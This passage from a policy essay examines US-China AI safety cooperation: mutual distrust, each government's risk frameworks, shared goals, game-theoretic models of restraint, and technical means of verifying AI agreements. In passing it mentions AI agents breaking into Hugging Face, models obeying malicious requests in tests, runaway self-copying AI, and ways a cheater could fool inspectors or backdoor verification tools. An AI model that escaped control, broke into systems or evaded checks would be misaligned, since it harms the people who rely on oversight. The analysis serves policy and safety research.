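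Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole in its existing controls. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Neither quoted a promise that the rule had broken. The presidents' published understandings on AI do not mention chips, so the charge of bad faith depends on something said in private or on a broad reading of what "stability" requires.

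China has also been left out of the groups where Western governments discuss AI safety. When the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, it included Kenya, Singapore and the European Union but not China. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that this decision weakened the prospects for cooperation. One practical reason for the decision was that China did not launch a counterpart institute until February 2025, but that reason no longer applies. The United States also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on a trade blacklist, so American companies need a license to send it controlled technology.

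Project Glasswing caused more resentment because it included so many other countries. By June 2026, institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos (Fortune, 2026). Leaving China out is easy to defend, because few governments would give a tool for finding security flaws to a country they accuse of secretly accessing their water systems' computers. Chinese users can also install the fixes when Glasswing's members repair widely used software. But nobody in the program has any reason to inspect software that only Chinese banks use.

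These experiences feed a broader suspicion that safety itself is a way to hold China back. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), it also demanded that the US prove, before any "substantive" discussions, that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Chinese officials attended the New York talks three weeks later even though the US had adopted no such rules, so the condition was less firm than it sounded.

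Chinese suspicion has some basis. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and for cooperation with China to achieve it, but also urging Washington to slow China's progress, partly by keeping the chip controls. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Amodei may sincerely believe that a safe slowdown requires a lead over China, but to a Chinese reader his proposal means accepting permanent second place in return for safety.

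American politicians have the opposite suspicion. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Within the same month, each government treated a slowdown as a plan to help the other.

### Intentions, competence and staying power

The word "distrust" covers several different doubts, and an arrangement that removes one of them may leave the others in place.

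| Doubt about the other government | American example | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions: does it want to keep the deal? | Chinese hackers inside US infrastructure | Chip controls meant to preserve an American lead |
| Competence: can it control its own AI? | DeepSeek models that obeyed most malicious requests in US tests | OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face |
| Staying power: will the promise survive at home? | Sudden reversals of Chinese policy | A new American president in 2029 |

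A government may trust another's intentions but doubt its competence. Washington usually treats China as the careless side. AsiaOne reported that after Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Yet the most alarming accidents on record were American. Khalid points out that the German wiki episode and the Hugging Face break-in involved no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. Beijing could be certain that the US government wanted to control its companies' AI agents and still doubt that it could.

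The United States has particular difficulty keeping its AI policies in place. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on returning to office, and because he cannot run again in 2028, a successor could reverse his policies too. Policy also changes within a single presidency. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and in July it allowed the sales again. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a list of companies aiding China's military, withdrew it without explanation, and issued a very similar one in June. That same month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, then let it return for selected American organizations only. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls this a "volatile approach".

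US government departments also disagree with each other. Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. A Chinese negotiator would have to guess which department's view would win.

American officials have less reason to worry about a change of leader in China, which has no presidential term limit, but Chinese policy can still change suddenly. Beijing defended its "zero-Covid" lockdowns for almost three years and then dropped them within weeks in December 2022. The following year, its foreign and defense ministers each disappeared from public view and lost their jobs. An American who had reached a private understanding with either man would have had to start again. US officials also say that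 China broke its 2015 pledge not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

Xiao writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust over time, while Chinese officials more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. If so, an American offer to start with inspections and build trust later could seem backwards to Beijing. But Xiao and Sun Chenghao, Chinese experts who work at the same Tsinghua center, both favor limited practical steps even without trust.

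### What the two publics and the experts think

Most people in both countries dislike the other country, though perhaps less than they did. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,605 American adults in March 2025 and found that 77 percent had an unfavorable view of China and a third called it an enemy, down from 81 and 42 percent a year earlier. The Tsinghua center's poll of the Chinese public gave the United States an average favorability score of 2.38 out of 5 in 2025, up from 1.85 the year before. Both polls predate Mythos and asked about the countries in general, so they measure the political mood in which leaders negotiate but not what people think of the other side's AI.

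Surveys of AI experts are rarer. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers which organizations they trusted to develop and use AI in the public interest. The researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in Chinese ones, but also in national militaries and Facebook. The survey predates the chip controls and the quarrel over distillation.

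More recent evidence about Chinese researchers is anecdotal. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a widely read blog post about the danger of Anthropic alone controlling the most advanced AI, and compared it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, found overwhelming support for Liu in online comments. People who comment on a viral post are not a representative sample, but Zhang worries that the Chinese group with the closest contact with American AI researchers is beginning to attribute American warnings to anti-Chinese ideology. Beijing would need this group's advice on whether an American safety concern was genuine.

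Zhang also describes political analysts in Beijing who look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot behind what American AI leaders say, and so miss how sincere many of those leaders are. This misreading is hard to correct because a sincere warning and a cynical one can be worded the same way.

### Evidence against the distrust

Scientists in the two countries have kept working together despite this distrust. *The AI Index 2023*, an annual report from Stanford University, found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. No other pair of countries wrote as many together. But the number grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest rise of the period. Most of these papers were also unrelated to safety, so they show that scientists can work together but reveal little about what their governments would accept.

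In Track II dialogues, experts meet without representing their governments. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen of these and similar semi-official talks since 2023, according to Thorbecke. The talks let each side hear what the other fears without a formal negotiation, but the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke challenge the distrust more directly. In 2025, they argued that China was not racing to build artificial general intelligence. They saw no sign of a huge state project and thought Beijing cared more about spreading AI through the economy. On this view, American companies were mostly racing each other and using China as the justification. Chinese models have since come much closer to the American ones, so the argument would need new evidence today. It also concerns only what Beijing was doing at the time, which could change.

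People with long experience of the rivalry also support talks. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of American "self-preservation". Her argument doesn't depend on goodwill from Beijing, which makes it persuasive in Washington. But she added that without talks the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them, a remark that would give any Chinese official who read it a new reason to keep the talks short.

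## Do the two governments want the same thing from AI safety?

Washington and Beijing fear several of the same harms from AI, above all that terrorists and criminals will get dangerous abilities from it. These shared fears give them a reason to cooperate, which even complete trust would not do by itself. They agree less about what to do, and they want incompatible outcomes because each hopes to lead.

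People who say that the two countries lack a shared understanding of the goal often conflate three questions: whether the governments fear the same harm, whether they favor the same remedy, and whether their commercial interests conflict. Suppose both governments fear that a terrorist will use an AI model to design a virus. One may want to keep such models locked away, while the other wants developers to remove dangerous biology from the training data. Even if they agreed on a remedy, each might still want its own companies to sell the safer models to the rest of the world.

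### The harms each government names

China's fullest official list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the country's internet regulator published in September 2025. It covers nearly thirty risks and is not binding. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it covers open models, jobs and catastrophes in much more depth than the 2024 version. The framework warns that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also describes a future in which AI suddenly becomes far more intelligent, copies itself, gathers resources and competes with humanity for control. For such emergencies, it proposes "circuit breakers" and a one-click way to stop a system.

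Sheehan and Singer think Beijing wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience, though the official English translation could suggest it was meant for foreign readers. The regulator published it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had led to draft technical standards within four months. But the framework does not rank the risks it lists, and concern about political content has so far driven China's binding rules.

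The closest American equivalent is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The White House expected the most powerful models to bring new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and told the government to test for them. It also backed research into how models reach their answers and how to control them. The plan has little about AI acting against its operators. Five months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had said "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

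The two governments have partly swapped positions in what they write about AI escaping human control. In documents collected in 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans discussed self-copying AI and the evasion of human control far more than the Chinese did. By late 2025, Beijing officially described this danger more explicitly than Washington did, although American companies and states still did more about it.

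A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that the United States stresses "existential risks" from "frontier models" as a strategic move, because doing so makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners. That complaint fits the Biden years better than the present, when American officials prefer to talk about winning.

### The word *anquan*

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which is about preventing accidents, from security, which is about protection against enemies. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. This causes trouble mainly because Chinese officials also use *anquan* for the security of the state, including against unwelcome opinions. Mixing up accidents and attacks would alone cause little trouble, since the two are hard to separate in AI anyway.

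China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, examined sample questions for the safety tests that chatbots must pass in China. A body that helped draft the official standard also helped write these questions. In them, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". The group then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some but added government-sponsored ones.

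Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to that standard, so they presumably used "safety" in much the same sense in their commitments. China Media Project therefore warns against believing that the two countries' ideas of AI safety are converging, a view it finds in Sheehan's work and in a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

The warning came out two months before Framework 2.0, which strengthened the case for convergence. The two views are still compatible, because Beijing added weapons and runaway AI to its list of risks and kept political content on it. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the framework's purpose as guarding national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

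Xi's repeated call for AI to stay under human control, which he made in Shanghai in July 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, raises the same difficulty. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech, one expert notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean several things, including political control. An AI agent running loose on the internet is outside the control of both its operators and the Communist Party, but an American chatbot that answers a question about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre as its developer intended is outside only the Party's control.

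The US government also cares about what models say. Under the AI Action Plan, officials check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and the government should buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". So neither government keeps politics out of AI policy. Negotiators can avoid most of this problem by naming the event they want to prevent, such as "help with making a pathogen", which is much harder to misread in translation than "AI safety".

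### Two glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and the Tsinghua center have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings (2024), the two teams decided they needed parallel glossaries, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese, so that each side would know exactly what the other meant. They published the first in August 2024. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes a session in Munich in February 2025 where they proposed 20 terms for AI risks. Each side later defined nine of them. None of the definitions is official. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the point was "understanding why we define things differently".

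The entries on "loss of control" show why this is useful. The American experts define it as a situation where humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or improves itself. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang found no established Chinese definition and proposed one that covers the American case but also any system that fails to work towards the objectives people intended. Taken literally, that definition would include a navigation app that sends drivers the wrong way.

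Li's entry also quotes a passage of Framework 2.0 about losing control over *knowledge* of weapons, meaning that terrorists could get that knowledge from an AI model. Americans would call that misuse. If Chinese officials sent a warning about this risk headed "loss of control", American officials might look for a runaway AI agent instead of terrorists using a chatbot.

The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of permanently harming at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or of making at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, 20 percent of the population is nearly 70 million people, so an engineered disease that killed 30 million Americans might not qualify. Officials should therefore not use this definition to decide when to warn each other.

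### A comparison of 44 documents

The most systematic attempt to find common ground is the study by Siddiqui and colleagues. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company papers, and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy discussed, and rated the overlap between the countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

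| Overlap | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; registration; labels on AI content |
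| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data and computing power |

The countries agreed more about risks than about remedies. They agreed most on uncontroversial goals, such as making systems reliable, which few governments would oppose. Agreement was rated only "moderate" on the topics that matter most for catastrophes, because the two sides approached them differently. American officials asked how much an AI model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

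These approaches can give opposite results. A model that refuses to name a poison passes a content test, but it could fail a test of how much help it gives if it guides a beginner through twenty harmless-looking laboratory steps.

The study is partly out of date. Its American half relies heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. On the Chinese side, a later draft of the main safety standard dropped its mention of chemical and biological weapons, but Framework 2.0 then dealt with them at length. The researchers also settled disagreements about how to judge passages by discussion, and did not measure how often they disagreed. Still, their main recommendation fits the more recent documents too. They want the two governments to discuss how to test for dangerous abilities and how to keep advanced AI away from nonstate groups, and to leave ordinary product standards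 to separate technical talks.

### Remedies

Beijing wants to govern AI through institutions that include every country. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for respect for national sovereignty and for the United Nations to be the "main channel". Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. It calls for risk assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats and emergency plans, all of which would fit in an American document. Most of the other points are about spreading AI, and they include an appeal to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

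In the same month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to found it (Fortune, 2026). At the conference that followed, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. A separate Chinese plan for international cooperation covers data, computing power and open-source models (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). All of this could help poorer countries and win China friends without making dangerous models safer.

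Washington rejects the whole approach. The AI Action Plan tells American diplomats to resist Chinese influence in international bodies and to export American AI to allies. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) had already found that the two countries disagreed about the UN's role and the values that AI rules should reflect. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against strong regulation and told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

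The two governments conflict most sharply over export controls, where each sees the other's approach to AI safety as part of the danger. In his Shanghai speech, Xi asked countries to keep AI secure and, in the same passage, to oppose "overstretching" national security or placing one country's security above that of others, according to China's State Council (2026). He was almost certainly thinking of American chip controls. Bessent regards a technological lead as a safety measure because he considers it the best defense against Chinese models, AsiaOne reports.

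The two governments are closer on domestic regulation than their speeches suggest. Sheehan and Singer think Beijing hopes that technical standards and tests will make heavy new regulation unnecessary. They also think it currently gives more weight to development than to risk. Trump would probably agree with that priority. Neither government has proposed slowing AI down as a whole.

### Are they in the same race?

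Many Americans assume that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Others, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, think China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy. If they are right, China would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, and the United States would have less to fear from holding back.

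The argument in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) rests largely on a talk by an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university, who described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to build AI with immediate uses, such as robots for factories. The expert said that there is some interest in AGI in China, but that the idea does not drive Party policy or most investment.

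One anonymous expert is weak evidence, but official policy supports the same view. In August 2025 China's government published its "AI+" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It set no date for building AGI. In Shenzhen, Xi called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth". Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could legally buy, because China was trying to build its own. If China were racing to build AGI, it would probably take every chip it could get.

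There is good evidence on the other side too. Kulacki concedes that the big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have both recently discussed AGI in public. Xiao also notes that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley by showing how close Chinese models had come. Since 2017, Beijing has officially aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. China's emphasis on practical uses may also result from its shortage of chips, in which case it could change once Chinese factories make enough of them.

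The contrast also depends on comparing the Chinese government with American companies. Most of the American AI Action Plan is about data centers, electricity, exports and getting people to use AI, much like the Chinese plans. In both countries the pursuit of AGI comes mainly from companies, and the American ones have far more money and computing power. The best reading of the evidence is that Beijing lets its companies pursue superintelligence without making it a national goal, and would not want to be left without it if the Americans succeeded.

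If Beijing mostly fears being left behind, a halt that also covered American companies would remove much of its reason to continue. But the United States would give up more in such a deal, because its companies are closer to superintelligence. To agree, American officials would have to believe that superintelligence was dangerous even under American control, and few have said so.

### Which goals do they share?

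| Goal | Do they share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weapons knowledge and hacking tools from terrorists and criminals | Yes | Both name the danger in documents written for their own officials |
| Preventing an AI accident from looking like an attack | Yes | Both would suffer from a mistaken retaliation, and both agreed to an incident channel |
| Keeping AI under human control | Partly in words only | Both want operators to be able to stop a system, but Beijing may also mean political control |
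| "Safe" AI | In words only | The Chinese term includes keeping political content in line |
| Spreading AI's benefits around the world | In words only | Each mainly wants other countries to use its own models |
| Global rules through the UN | No | Beijing wants them and Washington rejects them |
| Access to advanced chips | No | Washington sees its limits as protection, and Beijing sees them as the threat |
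| Leading in AI | No | Only one country can be ahead |

The entry on terrorists and criminals has the most support. Bessent raised it after the Beijing summit in May, and Xiao calls it the clearest opening for early cooperation. She points out that the chair's statement at the Shanghai conference in July included a call for more joint work against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international crime networks.

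### Is one shared fear enough?

A narrow fear is enough to pass the goal test. Whether it leads to cooperation depends on what the remedy costs and who pays.

Suppose China has a powerful open model that terrorists could download and misuse. Publishing it is worth 5 to China in users and influence, and adds 3 in expected harm to each country. China publishes it because 5 is more than 3, even though Beijing's fear of the terrorists is sincere. If American developers are about to publish a similar model with the same effects, the two governments can agree to withhold both. Each gives up 5 and avoids 6 in expected harm, 3 from each model.

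But the strongest American models are already closed, so Washington often has no such model to withhold and would have to offer something else. China loses 2 overall by withholding its model, while the United States gains 3, so a concession worth between 2 and 3 would satisfy both. If Beijing did not fear terrorists at all, it would ask for at least 5, and Washington would refuse. The shared fear therefore makes a bargain possible by reducing the concession Beijing needs, but Washington still has to make one, and Beijing most wants access to chips.

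Agreeing on hacking is harder than agreeing on biology because both governments want to keep AI hacking tools from criminals but also want such tools for their own spies and soldiers. Xiao proposes that the two sides agree on kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and on voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled attacks. Such an agreement would restrict the governments as well as criminals, so it would need much more than a shared fear of crime.

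Cooperation should be easiest on measures that don't affect which country leads in AI. Someone who designs a virus with AI still has to make it, and may order the DNA from a commercial supplier. The AI Action Plan requires research institutions that receive federal money to use suppliers that screen orders and customers. If Chinese suppliers also screened, and each government told the other about suspicious buyers as long as the other did the same, a terrorist refused by suppliers in one country could not simply order from the other. Neither government would have to slow its AI companies, share a model or agree on what *anquan* means.

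## Can checking take the place of trust?

Checking can replace much, but not all, of the trust that two rivals would otherwise need. In the assurance game, holding back was worthwhile for a government only if it was more than 75 percent sure that its rival would hold back too. If it could catch cheating early, it might need to be only about 33 percent sure. However, many of the tools for checking an AI agreement don't exist yet. The computing power used to train a model would be the easiest thing for inspectors to measure, but it is becoming a worse guide to what the model can do.

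### Does trust have to come first?

MacCarthy and Schonander advise against aiming for a binding treaty or even shared norms. They would have governments exchange technical practices first and leave red lines for later. A failed agreement could be worse than none, because if a pact on releasing models collapsed amid accusations, officials might stop sharing even their testing methods. Xiao adds that AI systems are complex, opaque and fast-changing, which makes a rival's intentions harder to verify than with most technologies.

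Others argue that rivals need agreements because they distrust each other, since a government that fully trusted another could just ask what it planned to do. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, countries might refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see their rivals doing the same. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification would let both countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other.

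Anyone who wants trust to come first has to explain how it would develop. Deborah Welch Larson argues in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* that states with compatible goals often fail to cooperate because they misread each other's motives. Her remedies include a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to start small, but the exchanges they propose would be a weak test of good faith because neither side would give up much by taking part.

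The two camps may also be thinking of different games. In a prisoner's dilemma, only the prospect of being caught and punished stops a government from cheating, so checking matters and trust hardly does. In an assurance game, a government's confidence in its rival can decide the outcome.

### How a government can earn trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states build this confidence in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A security seeker would return cooperation, while an expansionist would exploit it. Both kinds of state would make promises, so a promise doesn't reveal which kind a state is. A state can reveal more with a costly signal, a step that a security seeker would be willing to take and an expansionist would not.

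Suppose Washington makes American companies hold back their strongest new models for three months, whatever Beijing does. Beijing starts out 50 percent sure that the United States is a security seeker rather than an expansionist. It thinks a security seeker would order such a delay 60 percent of the time and an expansionist 10 percent of the time. After seeing the delay, Beijing should be about 86 percent sure (0.6/(0.6 + 0.1)). A speech about responsible AI would raise its confidence much less. If security seekers give such speeches 90 percent of the time and expansionists 80 percent, Beijing's confidence rises only to 53 percent.

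A sacrifice meant to reassure a rival can also increase suspicion if an untrustworthy state would be more willing to make it than a trustworthy one. Suppose that if Beijing responds to an American delay by holding back, a security-seeking America gains 4 from mutual restraint, while an expansionist America breaks its word and gains 7. If the security seeker loses 2 from the delay and the expansionist loses 8, because it cares more about its lead, only the security seeker would consider delaying. But if either would lose 5, the expansionist would accept that loss to gain 7, while the security seeker would not accept it to gain 4. Beijing should then become more suspicious when it sees the delay. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, gives the general condition for reassurance to work, which is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks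 for mutual cooperation.

Even the useful signal is risky, because the security seeker gives up 2 for a chance to gain 4. The delay makes sense only if Beijing is more than 50 percent likely to respond. Beijing also has to be able to see that the delay is real, since Washington would sacrifice almost nothing if it kept training in secret. And Beijing has to believe that Washington is giving something up. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), mentions that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed one training run to January 2027. A suspicious observer in Beijing could suppose that the company was waiting for better chips.

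Offensive realists doubt that signals can do much, because they think states must always assume the worst about each other. The existing evidence cannot settle this disagreement. Kydd uses history to illustrate the models, not to test them. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note that there is little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

### How checking lowers the bar

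The 75 percent threshold came from payoffs of 4 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone and −6 for holding back alone. Holding back alone has such a low payoff because the rival may build a long lead before anyone notices.

Now suppose that checks expose a secret project within weeks, and the government that held back can quickly restart its own work. Its loss falls from −6 to −1. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*q* − (1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 1, on average. Racing is still worth 2*q*. Restraint is better if 5*q* − 1 > 2*q*, so *q* only has to be more than one third. A government that was 72 percent sure its rival would hold back would have raced before, but would now hold back too.

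Early detection may also make cheating less rewarding. If a government that races alone gets only 1 before its rival catches up, the threshold falls further, to 25 percent. Trust becomes unnecessary only if a government loses nothing by holding back alone, which would require instant detection and response.

Real checks would miss some violations. If they catch a secret project 80 percent of the time, the average loss from holding back alone is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, and the threshold is 50 percent. If they catch it half the time, the threshold is about 64 percent. False alarms also raise the threshold. If detection is perfect but there is a 10 percent chance that a mistaken accusation ends an arrangement both sides were keeping, mutual restraint is worth 3.6 instead of 4, and the threshold rises from 33 to about 38 percent.

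These numbers depend on the government that held back being able to restart quickly. If it has lost its engineers or rented out its data centers, learning about the cheating within weeks won't help it much. Each side would therefore want to keep its teams and chips ready, which would make the other side nervous.

### What inspectors would need to know

Two reports from July 2025 examine how to check AI agreements in detail. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political chances of an agreement can depend on whether states can check it. They use pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make their conclusions more robust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts about checking projects that use thousands of advanced chips for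 several months. They assume that each country first declares what its large data centers are doing. Inspectors then have four questions to answer:

- Did the country really produce its declared models and their outputs in the way it says?
- Do those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test?
- Do the declared projects account for all the computing done in known data centers?
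- Are there any hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips?

A cheater will exploit whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering. If they would catch 90 percent of violations on the first three questions but only 20 percent on the last, their chance of catching a determined cheater is about 20 percent.

Inspectors also have to check compliance without taking secrets away with them. The Oxford Martin group notes that a scheme that suits traffic statistics would be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make rules credible without making states or companies expose their secrets.

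### Counting chips and watching buildings

Inspectors could record advanced chips as they leave the factory and then check that the chips stay where their owner says they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center. It rates this as highly feasible in less than two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. Counting the chips would reveal how much computing power a country has and where it is, which rival militaries would like to know about each other.

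Smuggled chips are an obvious weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that officials could pose as buyers or sellers to get inside smuggling networks. China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Nvidia's sales records.

A small error in counting chips could hide a large project. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. About 32,000 of them could do 10²⁶ operations in three months, and about 8,000 could do it in a year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors thought a country had 2 million H100s and were wrong by 5 percent, they could miss 100,000 chips, enough to run three such three-month projects at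 once.

Satellites can spot new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Neither side needs the other's permission to use them, and both already have good ones, so the images expose few new secrets. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, and stress that finding a data center is very different from knowing what its owner uses it for. Data centers can also be hard to find, since 32,000 H100 chips would need roughly 45 megawatts, a load small enough to hide inside a large industrial site.

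Power meters inside a data center would be more informative. Inspectors could estimate how much computing the electricity allowed and compare that with the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary ones. Baker and colleagues add that small projects could fall within the margin of error. Meters suitable for international use still need development.

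### Devices on and beside the chips

An AI chip could keep a protected record of the programs it runs, and inspectors could compare that record with what the owner declared. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. It is also among the hardest to trust, because a Chinese official would worry that an American chip was sending its records to the NSA, and an American official that a Chinese chip was leaving programs out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says today's chips probably could not withstand tampering by a government, so countries might have to replace many of them.

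Some chip designs would go further and block forbidden uses automatically. Either government would see such a chip as an off switch controlled by its rival, so Baker and colleagues suggest that blocking a use should require approval from several parties.

A separate device next to the chips avoids part of this problem, because both countries could inspect its design. Training a large model involves thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and this device, called a "network tap", could record that traffic so that it could be checked against the declared project. Engineers could add taps to existing data centers, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. The traffic contains a company's most valuable secrets, so the analysis would have to run on secure computers that report only whether the project matched its declaration.

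Inspectors could also repeat a small part of the training. Suppose a company saves a copy of its model every hour. An inspector picks one of these copies at random, repeats the next hour of training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next copy. If the company faked 10 percent of the hours, checking 30 random ones would expose at least one fake 96 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ is about 0.96. The inspector would do this on a small group of computers that both countries guard, so the model and data would never leave the building. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, and a cheating company might design code or data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list both among the problems to solve.

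Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, think that rivals could develop such tools together fairly safely, because most of the work confirms claims and does little to make AI more powerful. The main danger is that one side could hide a backdoor in a tool and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.

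These devices could also help Washington make the concession Beijing most wants, which is to relax its controls on chip exports. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could loosen bans that now cover whole countries. Chinese companies would get more chips, and American officials would know whether the Chinese military was using them. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept American monitoring equipment in return.

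### Inspectors, interviews and informants

Inspectors can visit data centers now, without new technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting visits to the largest sites and letting inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Bucknall and colleagues note that an inspector could still learn what hardware a site uses, where it is vulnerable and what security systems protect it, which is a serious objection for two countries that accuse each other of hacking. Inspectors would also see only the sites on the inspection list.

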